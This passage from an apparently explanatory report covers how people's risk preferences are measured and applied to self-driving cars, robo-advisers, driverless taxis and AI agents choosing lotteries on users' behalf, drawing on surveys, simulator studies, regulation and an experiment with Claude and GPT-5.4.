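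The people who switched early may have been concerned about fairness between individuals. In the third row, each member of the group faces a 0.5% risk, while the single worker would face 1%. Anyone who thinks that no individual should bear more risk than necessary has a reason to endanger the group, even though more people would die on average. A designer who mistook this view for a taste for risk would give the car the wrong policy.

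The even split at equal expected deaths is also hard to interpret. Everyone may have been indifferent, or half may have preferred the risk of a smaller but likelier accident and half the risk of a larger but less likely one. Each person judged only one situation, so the results fit both explanations. They therefore provide little evidence for or against pure risk aversion about lives, which Thoma expected to find in her rescue example.

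Other experiments found similar results on severity. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how likely each side was to be injured.

### Sharing everyday risks with other road users

Automated cars constantly have to choose where to drive in a lane, far more often than they have to choose a victim. Moving away from a lorry on one side brings the car closer to a cyclist on the other. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports how 1,807 Germans handled this kind of trade-off. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could drag it left or right to any of 99 positions. Driving closer to a vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and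 any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision.

People left the car in the middle only when the two vehicles carried equal numbers. Otherwise, on average, they moved it away from the fuller one. When one vehicle carried one person, each additional passenger in the other shifted the car's average position by about two steps. Going from one passenger in each vehicle to five in one and one in the other moved the car by about nine steps when it was empty, and by six or seven when participants imagined themselves inside. This difference could easily be due to chance.

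This result is surprising after Bonnefon's surveys, because a purely selfish passenger would stay in the middle. Any collision would kill her, so the number of passengers in the other cars shouldn't matter to her. Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back to check that they had understood this, and 99 of 108 correctly said that the middle was safest for the self-driving car.

The survey showed the chances of a collision only as red bars, so nobody can calculate exactly which position would minimise expected deaths, counting the passenger's own life like any other. With five people on the left and one on the right, a collision on the left would kill six people including the passenger, and one on the right would kill two. If each step towards a vehicle multiplies the chance of hitting it by some factor, and each step away divides it by the same factor, expected deaths are lowest where a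 collision on the right is three times as likely as one on the left, whatever the factor. Compared with the middle, that position lowers expected deaths by 13% and raises the passenger's own chance of dying by 15%.

The participants moved the car in the direction that reduces expected deaths, but without exact probabilities the study can't show whether they moved it far enough. It was also easy for them to be generous, because they knew that a collision was very unlikely and that nobody was really in the car. Krügel and Uhl concede that participants may not have identified with the passenger, and propose a version in which people lose money whenever "their" vehicle crashes.

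In dilemmas with certain deaths, people's answers do depend on whose perspective they take. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) found that most people would sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian, and that their preference shifted as the number of passengers grew. The preferences of people who took the pedestrian's perspective also shifted, but a self-protective difference remained even when the numbers were most unequal. The German survey may have found no such difference because people are less selfish about small risks, or because a picture of a yellow car didn't make the risk feel like their own.

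A larger study makes it unlikely that the German result was a fluke. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident as well as its probability, and the conflict between moral approval and self-protection disappeared in everyday traffic. The Germans in the earlier survey had given a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. In the new study, participants in all eight countries gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability called for.

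### Staying in the lane by default

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, a car could brake hard in its lane or swerve, and might hit someone either way. Participants' choices varied considerably with the probabilities of a collision when they knew them. When they didn't, they leaned towards staying in the lane, which many considered reasonable even where it didn't minimise the expected loss.

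Mobility Lab, a transport news site, reports that 70% of participants favoured staying in the lane when nobody knew how likely the car was to hit a bystander. Its summary, that people want the car to stay in the lane "even if more people will die", overstates the finding, because participants did respond to probabilities when they knew them.

The second experiment asked for judgements after a collision. People who learn that an action ended badly tend to think worse of the decision, even if it was sensible at the time. This effect was smaller for staying in the lane than for swerving. A company worried about public anger after a crash could take that as a reason to choose the default of staying in the lane, but the finding concerns blame and has no bearing on how many people the car would injure.

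Some of the preference for staying in the lane may also rest on a belief about physics. Krügel cites the philosopher Rebecca Davnall's argument that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash, because of how vehicles behave when they brake and steer. Someone who believes this may suspect that swerving is riskier than the odds given in the questionnaire. Her preference would then reflect doubt about those odds, not a willingness to accept extra expected harm for the sake of a rule. The designer should therefore test the brakes before adding a penalty for leaving the lane to the objective function.

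### How much safer than a human driver?

Other surveys ask how safe self-driving cars must be before people will accept them at all. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people. Some judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for self-driving cars, and others did the same for human-driven cars. The researchers compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups accepted. They found that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, with 75% to 80% less risk.

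However, half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the road. Liu and colleagues call this the broadly acceptable level. The survey therefore supports two very different safety targets, one based on the risk people would tolerate and the other on the risk they would be comfortable with.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 people, of the reasons behind such demands. One reason is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better than a person. Another is that most drivers think they are better than average. A driver who believes she has half as many crashes as the average person would see a car with 40% fewer crashes than average as a 20% increase in risk (0.6 against 0.5). The psychologist Michael Nees (2019) likewise found that people wanted self-driving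 cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be as drivers. Many people will therefore set a higher standard if a survey asks about cars "safer than you" rather than "safer than the average driver".

None of these questions requires respondents to give up anything for extra safety. They therefore have little reason to stop at four times as safe, and their answers are poor evidence of how much speed or money people would give up for it. An overall figure also leaves out who bears the risk, which is one reason Koopman and Widen reject any single measure of net risk as a test of acceptable safety. A designer can use the demands to forecast how reluctant people will be to accept the cars, but not to decide how large a gap in traffic the car should wait for.

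### Lottery answers and the decision to ride

If a person's general attitude to risk carried over to cars, a few lottery questions might be enough to choose her settings. Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Risk Preference and Adoption of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested part of this idea in Singapore. They asked people what sure sum would make them as happy as a 1%, 15%, 75% or 99% chance of $10,000. From each person's four answers they estimated two numbers, α and β, in a version of prospect theory that values a gain x at

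x^β, with a decision weight of w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

With α and β both equal to 1, a person values every lottery at its average. The medians among the 1,142 people in the analysis were 0.88 for α and 0.91 for β. Someone with those values would consider a 1% chance of $10,000 worth about $144, compared with an average payout of $100. So the median person departs only mildly from the average, but individuals differed enormously:

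| Position in the sample | α | Weight on a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.48 | 13% |
| Median | 0.88 | 2% |
| Upper quartile | 2.89 | Practically zero |

A quarter of Singaporeans probably don't completely ignore a 1% chance of $10,000. Two estimates from four hypothetical answers will be very noisy, even after Wang and Zhao excluded more than 800 people who skipped or misunderstood the questions or gave inconsistent answers. As in Frey and colleagues' data, the lottery measures were almost unrelated to self-ratings, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.05.

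Each participant then made seven hypothetical choices between walking, public transport, driving, ride-sharing and a shared self-driving car, with fares and travel times based on their actual commute. Adding α and β to the statistical model improved its fit significantly, though only by about 0.2% in log-likelihood. People with a higher β were more likely to choose the self-driving car over walking or public transport, but not over driving or ride-sharing.

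The result for α is odder. People who overweighted small probabilities were more likely to choose the self-driving car over driving themselves, even though they should be especially afraid of a rare software failure. Perhaps they also overweighted the chance of causing a crash while driving. Wang and Zhao can't tell whether they did, because the survey didn't include the chance of a crash in any vehicle.

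They nonetheless conclude that people will use self-driving cars less than is socially optimal, and that governments might subsidise rides for older and poorer people, who appeared more cautious. They treat average value as the correct standard for everyone. They also take a weighting function estimated from lotteries that contained only gains and apply it to possible losses on the road, although Tversky and Kahneman had found hardly any link between an individual's attitudes to likely gains and unlikely losses.

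In *The Effects of Risk Preferences on Consumers' Reference-Dependent Choices for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liang, Qian and colleagues surveyed people in five Chinese cities and used lotteries to measure their loss aversion. Respondents compared privately owned and shared self-driving cars with a conventional car. Those with a higher tolerance for risk were more inclined towards both kinds of self-driving car. Losses relative to the conventional car, such as a higher price, influenced choices more than gains, such as a shorter walk at the end of the trip. These losses also influenced choices more than the loss aversion people showed in the lotteries.

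The survey estimated how much people would pay for several features of a privately owned self-driving car. They would pay 28,880 yuan more if the driver was no longer liable for crashes, and 30,710 yuan more for better protection of their data. They would pay only 3,582 yuan to save 1,000 yuan a year in running costs, so they wanted their money back in under four years. A carmaker can use these figures to decide what to sell. But the liability figure reflects a preference about who pays after a crash, and doesn't show whether people want the car to drive more or less cautiously.

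### What people choose in simulators

People who have never ridden in a self-driving car have to imagine how a "cautious" or "assertive" one feels. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues (2017) had fifteen participants experience different driving styles in a simulator. The participants first drove the simulated car themselves. In a later session they rode as passengers while it drove in several styles, including an aggressive one, a defensive one and their own. The researchers did not tell them which ride reproduced their own driving.

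Participants preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, although they had expected to want one that drove like them. They often mistook the style they liked for their own. Both of the obvious ways to set the car's policy would therefore have failed. Copying how people drive, the closest thing here to a revealed preference, would have made the car too aggressive for them. If asked whether they wanted the car to drive like them, they would have said yes because they were wrong about how they drove.

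A simulator study of fifteen people can't establish how much more cautious the car should be, and the participants' preferences varied between traffic situations. But it makes sense that people would want more caution as passengers than as drivers, because passengers have given up control of the car.

Virtual reality lets researchers stage dilemmas that would be unethical on a real road. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025) argues that answers given in virtual reality are more useful to engineers because the conditions are closer to real life. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2014) gave the same people dilemmas as text and in virtual reality, and found that they were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality. Leon Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) had 105 people steer a virtual car towards one of two obstacles, such as a person or an animal. The participants'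 choices were less consistent when they had one second to decide instead of four.

A designer has no reason to copy the hurried answers, since a car's programmers have months to decide. People's answers also seem to depend on their role. *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which people programming a car were more willing than people driving in a simulator to endanger the car's occupants instead of pedestrians. If role does matter, asking people for a policy and asking them to drive produce different answers for reasons largely unrelated to how realistic the setting is.

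### Mice and real consequences

Even in virtual reality, participants know that nobody will get hurt. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets led participants to believe that real mice would be hurt. Each participant stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. They were told that a machine would give the five mice a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Other participants only read about the situation and said what they would do.

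Of those facing live mice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who imagined the situation. The share who let the five mice take the shock was about twice as high in the hypothetical version. Participants had answered standard trolley dilemmas beforehand, and their answers didn't predict who would press the button but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision, such as how uncomfortable it made them.

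Defenders of trolley dilemmas reply that psychologists designed them to study moral reasoning, not to forecast behaviour. That is a fair defence of the psychology, but it doesn't help a carmaker who wants to forecast behaviour from the answers. Still, a majority in both versions chose to spare the five mice, so a survey would have identified the more popular policy and only underestimated its support. The experiment also didn't test how people respond to risk, since the shock seemed certain whichever cage received it. No comparable experiment has tested whether people would accept a small real risk for strangers as readily as the Germans did when they moved a yellow car on a screen.

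### Using the answers in a driving policy

Carmakers could use such answers when programming how a car weighs risks. Krügel and Uhl describe patents in which Google and later Waymo, its self-driving car company, set out how a car could score each manoeuvre by its expected harm, with a penalty for each kind of bad event. The patents do not specify who chooses the penalties. Survey participants in all eight countries took severity into account, which supports making the penalty for a collision grow with the number of people it would harm.

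Krügel and Uhl also argue for relying on what people say rather than what they do. A driver in a hurry might pass a cyclist more closely than she thinks is right. A self-driving car could apply her own principles by keeping the distance she would choose in a calm moment. This argument is strong where the stated preference is well informed, but weaker where people misjudge their own driving, as Basu's participants did, or where their answer would change once they had to live with the consequences. Critics also object, as Krügel notes, that a survey records preferences without the arguments for them, and that some popular preferences, such as racist ones, should not influence how a car drives.

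Passengers' willingness to accept a little risk for others would matter most if it made others much safer. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) tested this in traffic simulations. The software planned the car's route by counting only the risk to the car, only the risk to others, or everyone's risk. Counting everyone's risk raised the car's own risk slightly and cut the risk to other road users significantly. Counting only other people's risk performed worst, because it put so much risk on the car. The German participants' answers best fit the approach that counted everyone's risk, since most of them moved the car without abandoning their own safety.

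A general wish for caution is hard to turn into a policy. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts discussed ordinary situations such as whether to overtake. They consistently emphasised reducing risk, but noted that a car which stays behind another vehicle may be safe at first and less safe the longer it hesitates. A passenger who asks for a "defensive" car may not realise that waiting can be the riskier option. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) recommends that researchers study such choices, including how assertive a car should be in heavy traffic and whether it should hurry when its passenger has a connection to catch.

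Such questions need to specify how much longer the safer option takes. Two settings for the same trip might carry a 1 in 10 million and a 2 in 10 million chance of killing the passenger. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million for preventing a death, the safer setting is worth $1.32 more per trip. For someone who values her time at $20 an hour, that justifies a delay of about four minutes. Hardly anyone could feel the difference between those two risks in a simulator, and none of the surveys here asked people to trade it for time. To get their answer, a designer would have to show them both numbers, explain what they mean over years of travel, and check that the answer changes when the risk does.

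## Records from automated investment services and driverless taxis

Automated investment services (robo-advisers) and driverless taxis already take risks on behalf of paying customers. A robo-adviser sets a separate policy for each client based on the client's answers to a questionnaire. A driverless taxi operator chooses one policy for all passengers, so a passenger can only choose whether to ride.

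### From answers to a portfolio

A robo-adviser gives points for each answer to a questionnaire, adds them up to get a risk score, and looks up the matching portfolio. Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service, which combines software with human advisers, managed $115 billion in early 2019. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, describe how the service profiles clients on their goals, risk tolerance, investment horizon and demographic characteristics before proposing a plan.

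Here is an invented service with three questions, each worth up to ten points:

| Question | Client's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | In more than ten years | 10 |
| What would you do if your portfolio fell by 20% in a month? | Sell some of it | 3 |
| How willing are you to take financial risks, from 0 to 10? | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the service puts 20% of a client's money in stocks, plus two percentage points for each point of her score. This client scores 18, so she gets 56% in stocks and the rest in bonds. If she had answered "do nothing" to the second question, which is worth seven points, she would have got 64%. With savings of $50,000, she would have $4,000 more in stocks and would lose an extra $1,200 if stocks fell by 30%.

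The first question is about her plans, the second is a hypothetical choice and the third is a self-rating. Her answers don't determine how many points of willingness should make up for a shorter horizon, or why each point should be worth two percentage points of stocks. The firm decides both. Adding the points also hides contradictions. A client with the same horizon who rates herself 8 but would sell everything after a fall (no points) also scores 18 and gets the same 56%, though she is much more likely to sell at the worst moment. Wealthfront, an American service, partly addresses this by comparing the client's willingness to take risks with her financial capacity for them and giving more weight to whichever is lower.

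The finance researchers Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz (2018) examined how robo-advisers turn clients' answers into portfolio recommendations. The services asked few questions, and some of those had no effect on the recommendation. In *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, a CFA Institute summary of their work, Ross (2019) adds that the services follow no prescribed norm and that their methods can be simplistic. Comparisons of dozens of American and German services show that the software distinguishes cautious clients from bold ones, but that different services recommend quite different portfolios for the same type of investor.

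*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* reports a national survey of experienced American investors, in which the order of the listed choices significantly changed their answers to risk questions that robo-advisers commonly use. A human adviser might notice that a client had just ticked the first box, but a fully automated service uses the answer to choose the portfolio without that check.

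### Stated tolerance and actual portfolios

Comparing robo-adviser clients' risk scores with the portfolios they hold is circular, because the score determines the portfolio unless the client overrides the recommendation. The comparison is more informative for accounts with human advisers, who can depart from the client's answers.

Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied Canadian accounts of this kind in *Retail Financial Advice*. According to Alpha Architect's summary of the study, also titled *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), the data cover 581,044 clients of 5,920 advisers between 1999 and 2012. Clients' stated risk tolerance, age, horizon, financial knowledge and other attributes together explained only about 12% of the variation in the share of their money in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to about 30%. The adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted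 what the clients held, and the adviser still had an effect when the researchers followed clients who switched advisers.

In the 2014 version of their study, Foerster and colleagues also found that advisers led their clients to take more risk, which raised the clients' expected returns. So the weak link between clients' answers and their portfolios doesn't prove that the answers were bad. The advisers may have ignored good answers, or corrected clients who were too cautious for their own goals, though neither explains why clients' portfolios so closely resembled their adviser's own.

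A robo-adviser at least gives identical portfolios to two clients who give identical answers. But if another firm's software would have put 20 percentage points more of each client's portfolio in stocks, the choice of firm affects how much risk they take, as the choice of adviser did in Canada.

### What clients do when markets fall

Clients who answer the question about a 20% fall are predicting their own behaviour, and the 2008 financial crisis tested such predictions. Arvid Hoffmann, Thomas Post and Joost Pennings (2013) matched monthly surveys of a Dutch broker's clients with their trades. In the worst months, the clients' stated risk tolerance fell and they saw investing as riskier. Yet on the whole they kept trading and didn't move to safer portfolios. A service that had cut their stocks as soon as their answers changed would have done what most of them didn't do themselves.

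Researchers disagree about whether the 2008 financial crisis changed people's risk tolerance. Martin Weber, Elke Weber and Alen Nosić (2013) surveyed customers of a British online broker every three months and found their attitudes to risk fairly stable. The customers' expectations of risk and return did change, which altered how much they wanted to invest. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2018) found that clients of an Italian bank had become much more risk averse after the crash, including clients who had lost nothing. They suspected that fear was the cause, and showed that students who watched a brutal scene from a horror film also became more cautious about lotteries.

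If beliefs drive the change, a robo-adviser should keep the client's risk score and give her better information about returns. If fear drives it, the firm has to decide whether to base the policy on her preferences when she is calm or when she is frightened. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence of the opposite problem at Betterment, another American service, where clients tend to choose riskier portfolios after the market has done well.

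### Learning from choices and asking again

Alsabah and colleagues propose learning a client's risk aversion from the portfolios she picks. The basic inference is simple. Suppose stocks are expected to earn 5 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20%, and the client chooses the share of stocks, s, that maximises

0.05·s − (θ ÷ 2)·0.04·s²

where 0.04 is the variance of stock returns (0.20 squared) and θ is her risk aversion. Her best choice is s = 1.25 ÷ θ. A client who puts half her money in stocks therefore has a θ of 2.5.

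That number is accurate only if the assumption about her beliefs is correct. If she expects stocks to earn just 3 percentage points more, the same choice implies a θ of 1.5. A robo-adviser that assumed she shared its own higher forecast would conclude that she was considerably more cautious than she is, and would put too little of her money in stocks even when it had good reason to expect high returns.

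Alsabah and colleagues address a different difficulty. An investor follows her risk preference only on average and makes mistakes in individual choices, so the service can't infer θ from one portfolio and must watch several. Her risk aversion may also change with the market. Asking for new choices takes the client time and effort, but without new choices the service acts on an out-of-date estimate, and their method balances these two problems. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) instead models the client's expected utility from pairwise comparisons, which are easier to answer than a request for a whole portfolio. Such a model will misrepresent the preferences of clients whose choices violate the independence axiom.

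Agostino Capponi, Sveinn Ólafsson and Thaleia Zariphopoulou (2022) give a reason for automated investment services not to ask clients about their risk preferences too often. In their model, a client's risk preference changes with her age, her circumstances and the economy, but what she reports also reflects recent market returns. Frequent questioning keeps the service up to date, but it also lets her panic or excitement affect the portfolio. They argue that she earns a better return for the risk taken if the service resists her wish to sell in a downturn, when the reward for holding stocks is typically higher. The result comes from a model in which the service can tell a bias from a real change in preference. A client may also have a good reason to sell, such as having just lost her job.

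### What regulation requires of the questionnaire

European regulation requires a firm that gives investment advice to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including ability to bear losses), and objectives (including risk tolerance). The firm must make sure clients are likely to understand the questions and must take steps to catch inconsistent answers. If it can't get the information, it must not recommend an investment. A firm that provides periodic assessments must review them at least once a year.

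In its guidelines, the European Securities and Markets Authority tells firms to avoid self-assessments of risk tolerance. It suggests using graphs and concrete figures to ask clients what they would choose under uncertainty or how they would react to a loss. Self-ratings predict everyday risk taking better than lottery tasks do, but an answer such as "I could accept a loss of 15% in a year" is easier to turn into a portfolio.

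In the United States, investment advisers, including robo-advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in the client's best interest. Advisers must make a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's finances, experience and goals, and keep the information up to date. In 2017, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, advised robo-advisers to consider whether their questions were clear, whether they gathered enough information, and how the software would handle conflicting answers.

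Neither set of rules specifies how many points an answer receives or what share of the portfolio goes into stocks at a given score. Two firms can therefore fully comply and still give the same client very different portfolios.

### Wary polls and record ridership

Robo-advisers at least use their clients' stated preferences in setting investment policy. With driverless taxis, the public's behaviour seems to contradict its stated preferences.

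Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), and 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car. Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy. Meanwhile, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state and 50% more than a year earlier.

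A small minority can easily produce that many rides. California has about 31 million adults. If 7% of them are very comfortable with driverless cars, which is the national share, those roughly 2.2 million people could account for every ride by taking two each in three months. We also can't infer the number of riders from the number of rides, since the September total could come from 1.5 million people who each tried the service once or from 51,000 who used it every day. Waymo evidently has some very regular customers. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes an invitation-only plan that offers them priority matching and free cancellations.

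In Pew's data, 40% of people who had ridden were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. This difference doesn't show that riding makes people comfortable, because people choose whether to ride. The same numbers would appear if riding changed nobody's mind and comfortable people were about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride.

Asking riders whether they changed their minds gives better evidence that experience matters. In an October 2026 survey by the car-market company Cox Automotive, 83% of riders said that riding had improved their view, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). These people had still chosen to ride, and they may not remember their earlier opinion accurately.

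Survey estimates of the number of robotaxi riders differ widely. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* gives Cox's figure as 18% of Americans, while Pew's is 5%. The higher figure is hard to believe. Applied to all American adults, it would mean nearly 50 million riders, but Waymo's whole California service provided about 8.3 million rides from April to September, many presumably to repeat customers.

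Riders learn little about the risk of a crash from experience, as with other rare faults. Hubbard puts Waymo's collision rate in the third quarter at 6.0 per million miles, counting even minor contact, and the average passenger trip at 4.25 miles. If collisions are as common with passengers as without, there is about one for every 39,000 rides, and 99.7% of people who had taken 100 rides would never have been in one. If the cars crashed twice as often, nearly all of these riders would still never have been in a collision.

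The polls don't measure risk preferences alone either, since someone may avoid driverless taxis out of sympathy for taxi drivers without wanting a more cautious car. The urban planning researcher Behram Wali and colleagues analysed answers from 4,631 Americans. More than 62% probably or definitely wouldn't want to ride in a driverless vehicle, and around 85% expected such vehicles to lead to job losses. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that people's willingness to ride was linked to their fears about jobs and inequality.

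### Price, waiting time and freeways

Ridership also depends on the alternatives. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Many people paid the extra $5 or $6, which might suggest that they value safety highly.

Safety is unlikely to explain most of the extra fare. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles traveled, or roughly 5 per 100 million trips of 4.25 miles. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million for preventing a death, removing that entire risk would be worth about 67 cents a trip. Unless riders care far more about crashes than this, or greatly overestimate the danger of an Uber, they must be paying most of the extra fare for something else, such as privacy, novelty or not having to tip.

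A change in the service can also look like a change in attitudes. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after its cars had trouble with construction zones, and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 315,000 rides a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September. The freeway pause, which made some trips slower or impossible, could explain the dip, but so could a summer of worrying news about the cars. The ride counts don't separate these explanations, and California's approval of a much larger service area in August makes the recovery harder to interpret.

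### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars were once known for yielding to others. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported from San Francisco that by late 2025 they were changing lanes more boldly and setting off as soon as a light turned green. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand in such a busy city. He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

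In one of his examples, a car is stuck behind a delivery truck and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. Traffic rules forbid both crossing the line and obstructing the road. A human driver would go round, and Waymo's cars now do so too. Someone at the company therefore had to judge when the delay justifies crossing the line, much as the designer of the delivery robot had to trade minutes against late dinners.

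People's reactions depended on whether they were riding in the car or walking near it. A passenger who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos told Bindley that she used to avoid them downtown because they got stuck, but now found them at least as agile as an Uber. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had cleared the front of the car, and he preferred the old driving style. Ride counts reflect the passenger's approval but not the pedestrian's objection.

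A driverless car can be called cautious because it crashes less or because it hesitates more. In Cox's survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in one wanted driverless cars to be significantly safer than human drivers, while 27% of respondents thought a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant. A company could satisfy both groups with a car that hesitates less and crashes less. Waymo says it has had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and its collision rate in California in the third quarter of 2026 was the lowest of the seven quarters that the regulator has published in its current format. Greater assertiveness evidently didn't cause a surge in collisions, but it may still have made some situations more dangerous, since simultaneous changes to the software and the service area could have hidden the effect.

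Regulators have responded to particular failures and not to assertiveness as such. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but couldn't ticket a car without a driver. California law has since allowed officers to send the company a notice of the violation. Other interventions were more serious:

- School buses: Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass buses with flashing red lights. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine whether the repair had worked, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports.
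- Emergency services: in July 2026, NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, according to Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*.
- Freeways: on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department calls them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

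The bolder driving style may not explain all of these incidents, because the regulators also describe cars that failed to recognise or respond properly to buses, closures and emergency vehicles. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone hasn't accounted for the risk of entering it, so a more cautious objective function might not have kept it out.

### What a ride reveals

A choice reveals preferences only among the options the chooser had. A passenger in San Francisco can choose among a Waymo, an Uber and the bus, which differ in price, route, waiting time, privacy and safety, but she can't choose between a Waymo that waits for a four-second gap in traffic and one that accepts three seconds. If she takes the Waymo, her choice shows that she preferred the Waymo overall, given what she believed about its safety, but not whether she wanted it to drive a little more boldly or more carefully.

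Waymo could learn more about passengers' risk preferences by offering gentle and brisk driving settings on the same route at the same fare, and telling passengers how long each would take and how risky it was. This would still leave out pedestrians, cyclists and everyone else outside the car, who can't show their preferences by declining a ride. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. The poll was conducted for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

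## Experiments in which an AI agent chooses on a person's behalf

Unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, the user of an AI agent can tell it how much risk to take, either by writing an instruction or by showing it her past choices. Ellis and Huang illustrate the problem with instructions by imagining a traveller who tells her agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Ellis and Huang's experiment compared the two ways of telling an agent about a person's attitude to risk.

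### Past choices against written instructions

Each of the 267 participants first made 13 choices between two lotteries. She then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would face similar lotteries on her behalf, and could look back at her own choices while writing it. Finally, she made 13 new choices herself. For each person, Ellis and Huang ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 once with her earlier choices and once with her instruction, and counted how many of her new choices it predicted correctly each time.

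Participants had a reason to take every step seriously, because a random draw decided whether each person's bonus would depend on her own new choices, those of one of the two agents, or those of whichever agent she had picked to act for her. Participants didn't know that their new choices would also be used to judge the agents' accuracy, so they had no reason to stick to their instructions just to make an agent look accurate.

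| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude, with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude, with her written instruction | 71% |
| Claude, with an instruction that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude, with her 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected utility model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over written instructions is statistically significant, and it appeared in easy, hard and Allais-type questions. The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance. The bottom row shows a standard economic model that describes each person by one coefficient of risk aversion and allows for random error. A frontier AI model did no better than this with the same data. Cumulative prospect theory gave similar results.

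An agent doesn't need all 13 choices. With two choices from the hard questions, or two from the Allais-type ones, Claude did as well as with a written instruction. Two easy choices raised its accuracy only to 68%. In some of the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better than the other, so an agent can learn little about a person from the answer.

Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar main results. The two models differed when they received both the choices and the instruction. For Claude, these pointed to different lotteries in 25% of cases, and it followed the instruction in 67% of those. When the two conflicted for GPT-5.4, it followed the instruction 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

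Because there were only two lotteries to choose from, one of the predictions must be right whenever they conflict. A three-point advantage over all questions therefore means that the choices gave the right answer in about 56% of the conflicts Claude faced. Claude tended to follow the other source, which was slightly less accurate in these cases. A company that gives its agent both kinds of information should decide which one takes priority, because otherwise the priority will depend on which model it uses.

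### Why the instructions fell short

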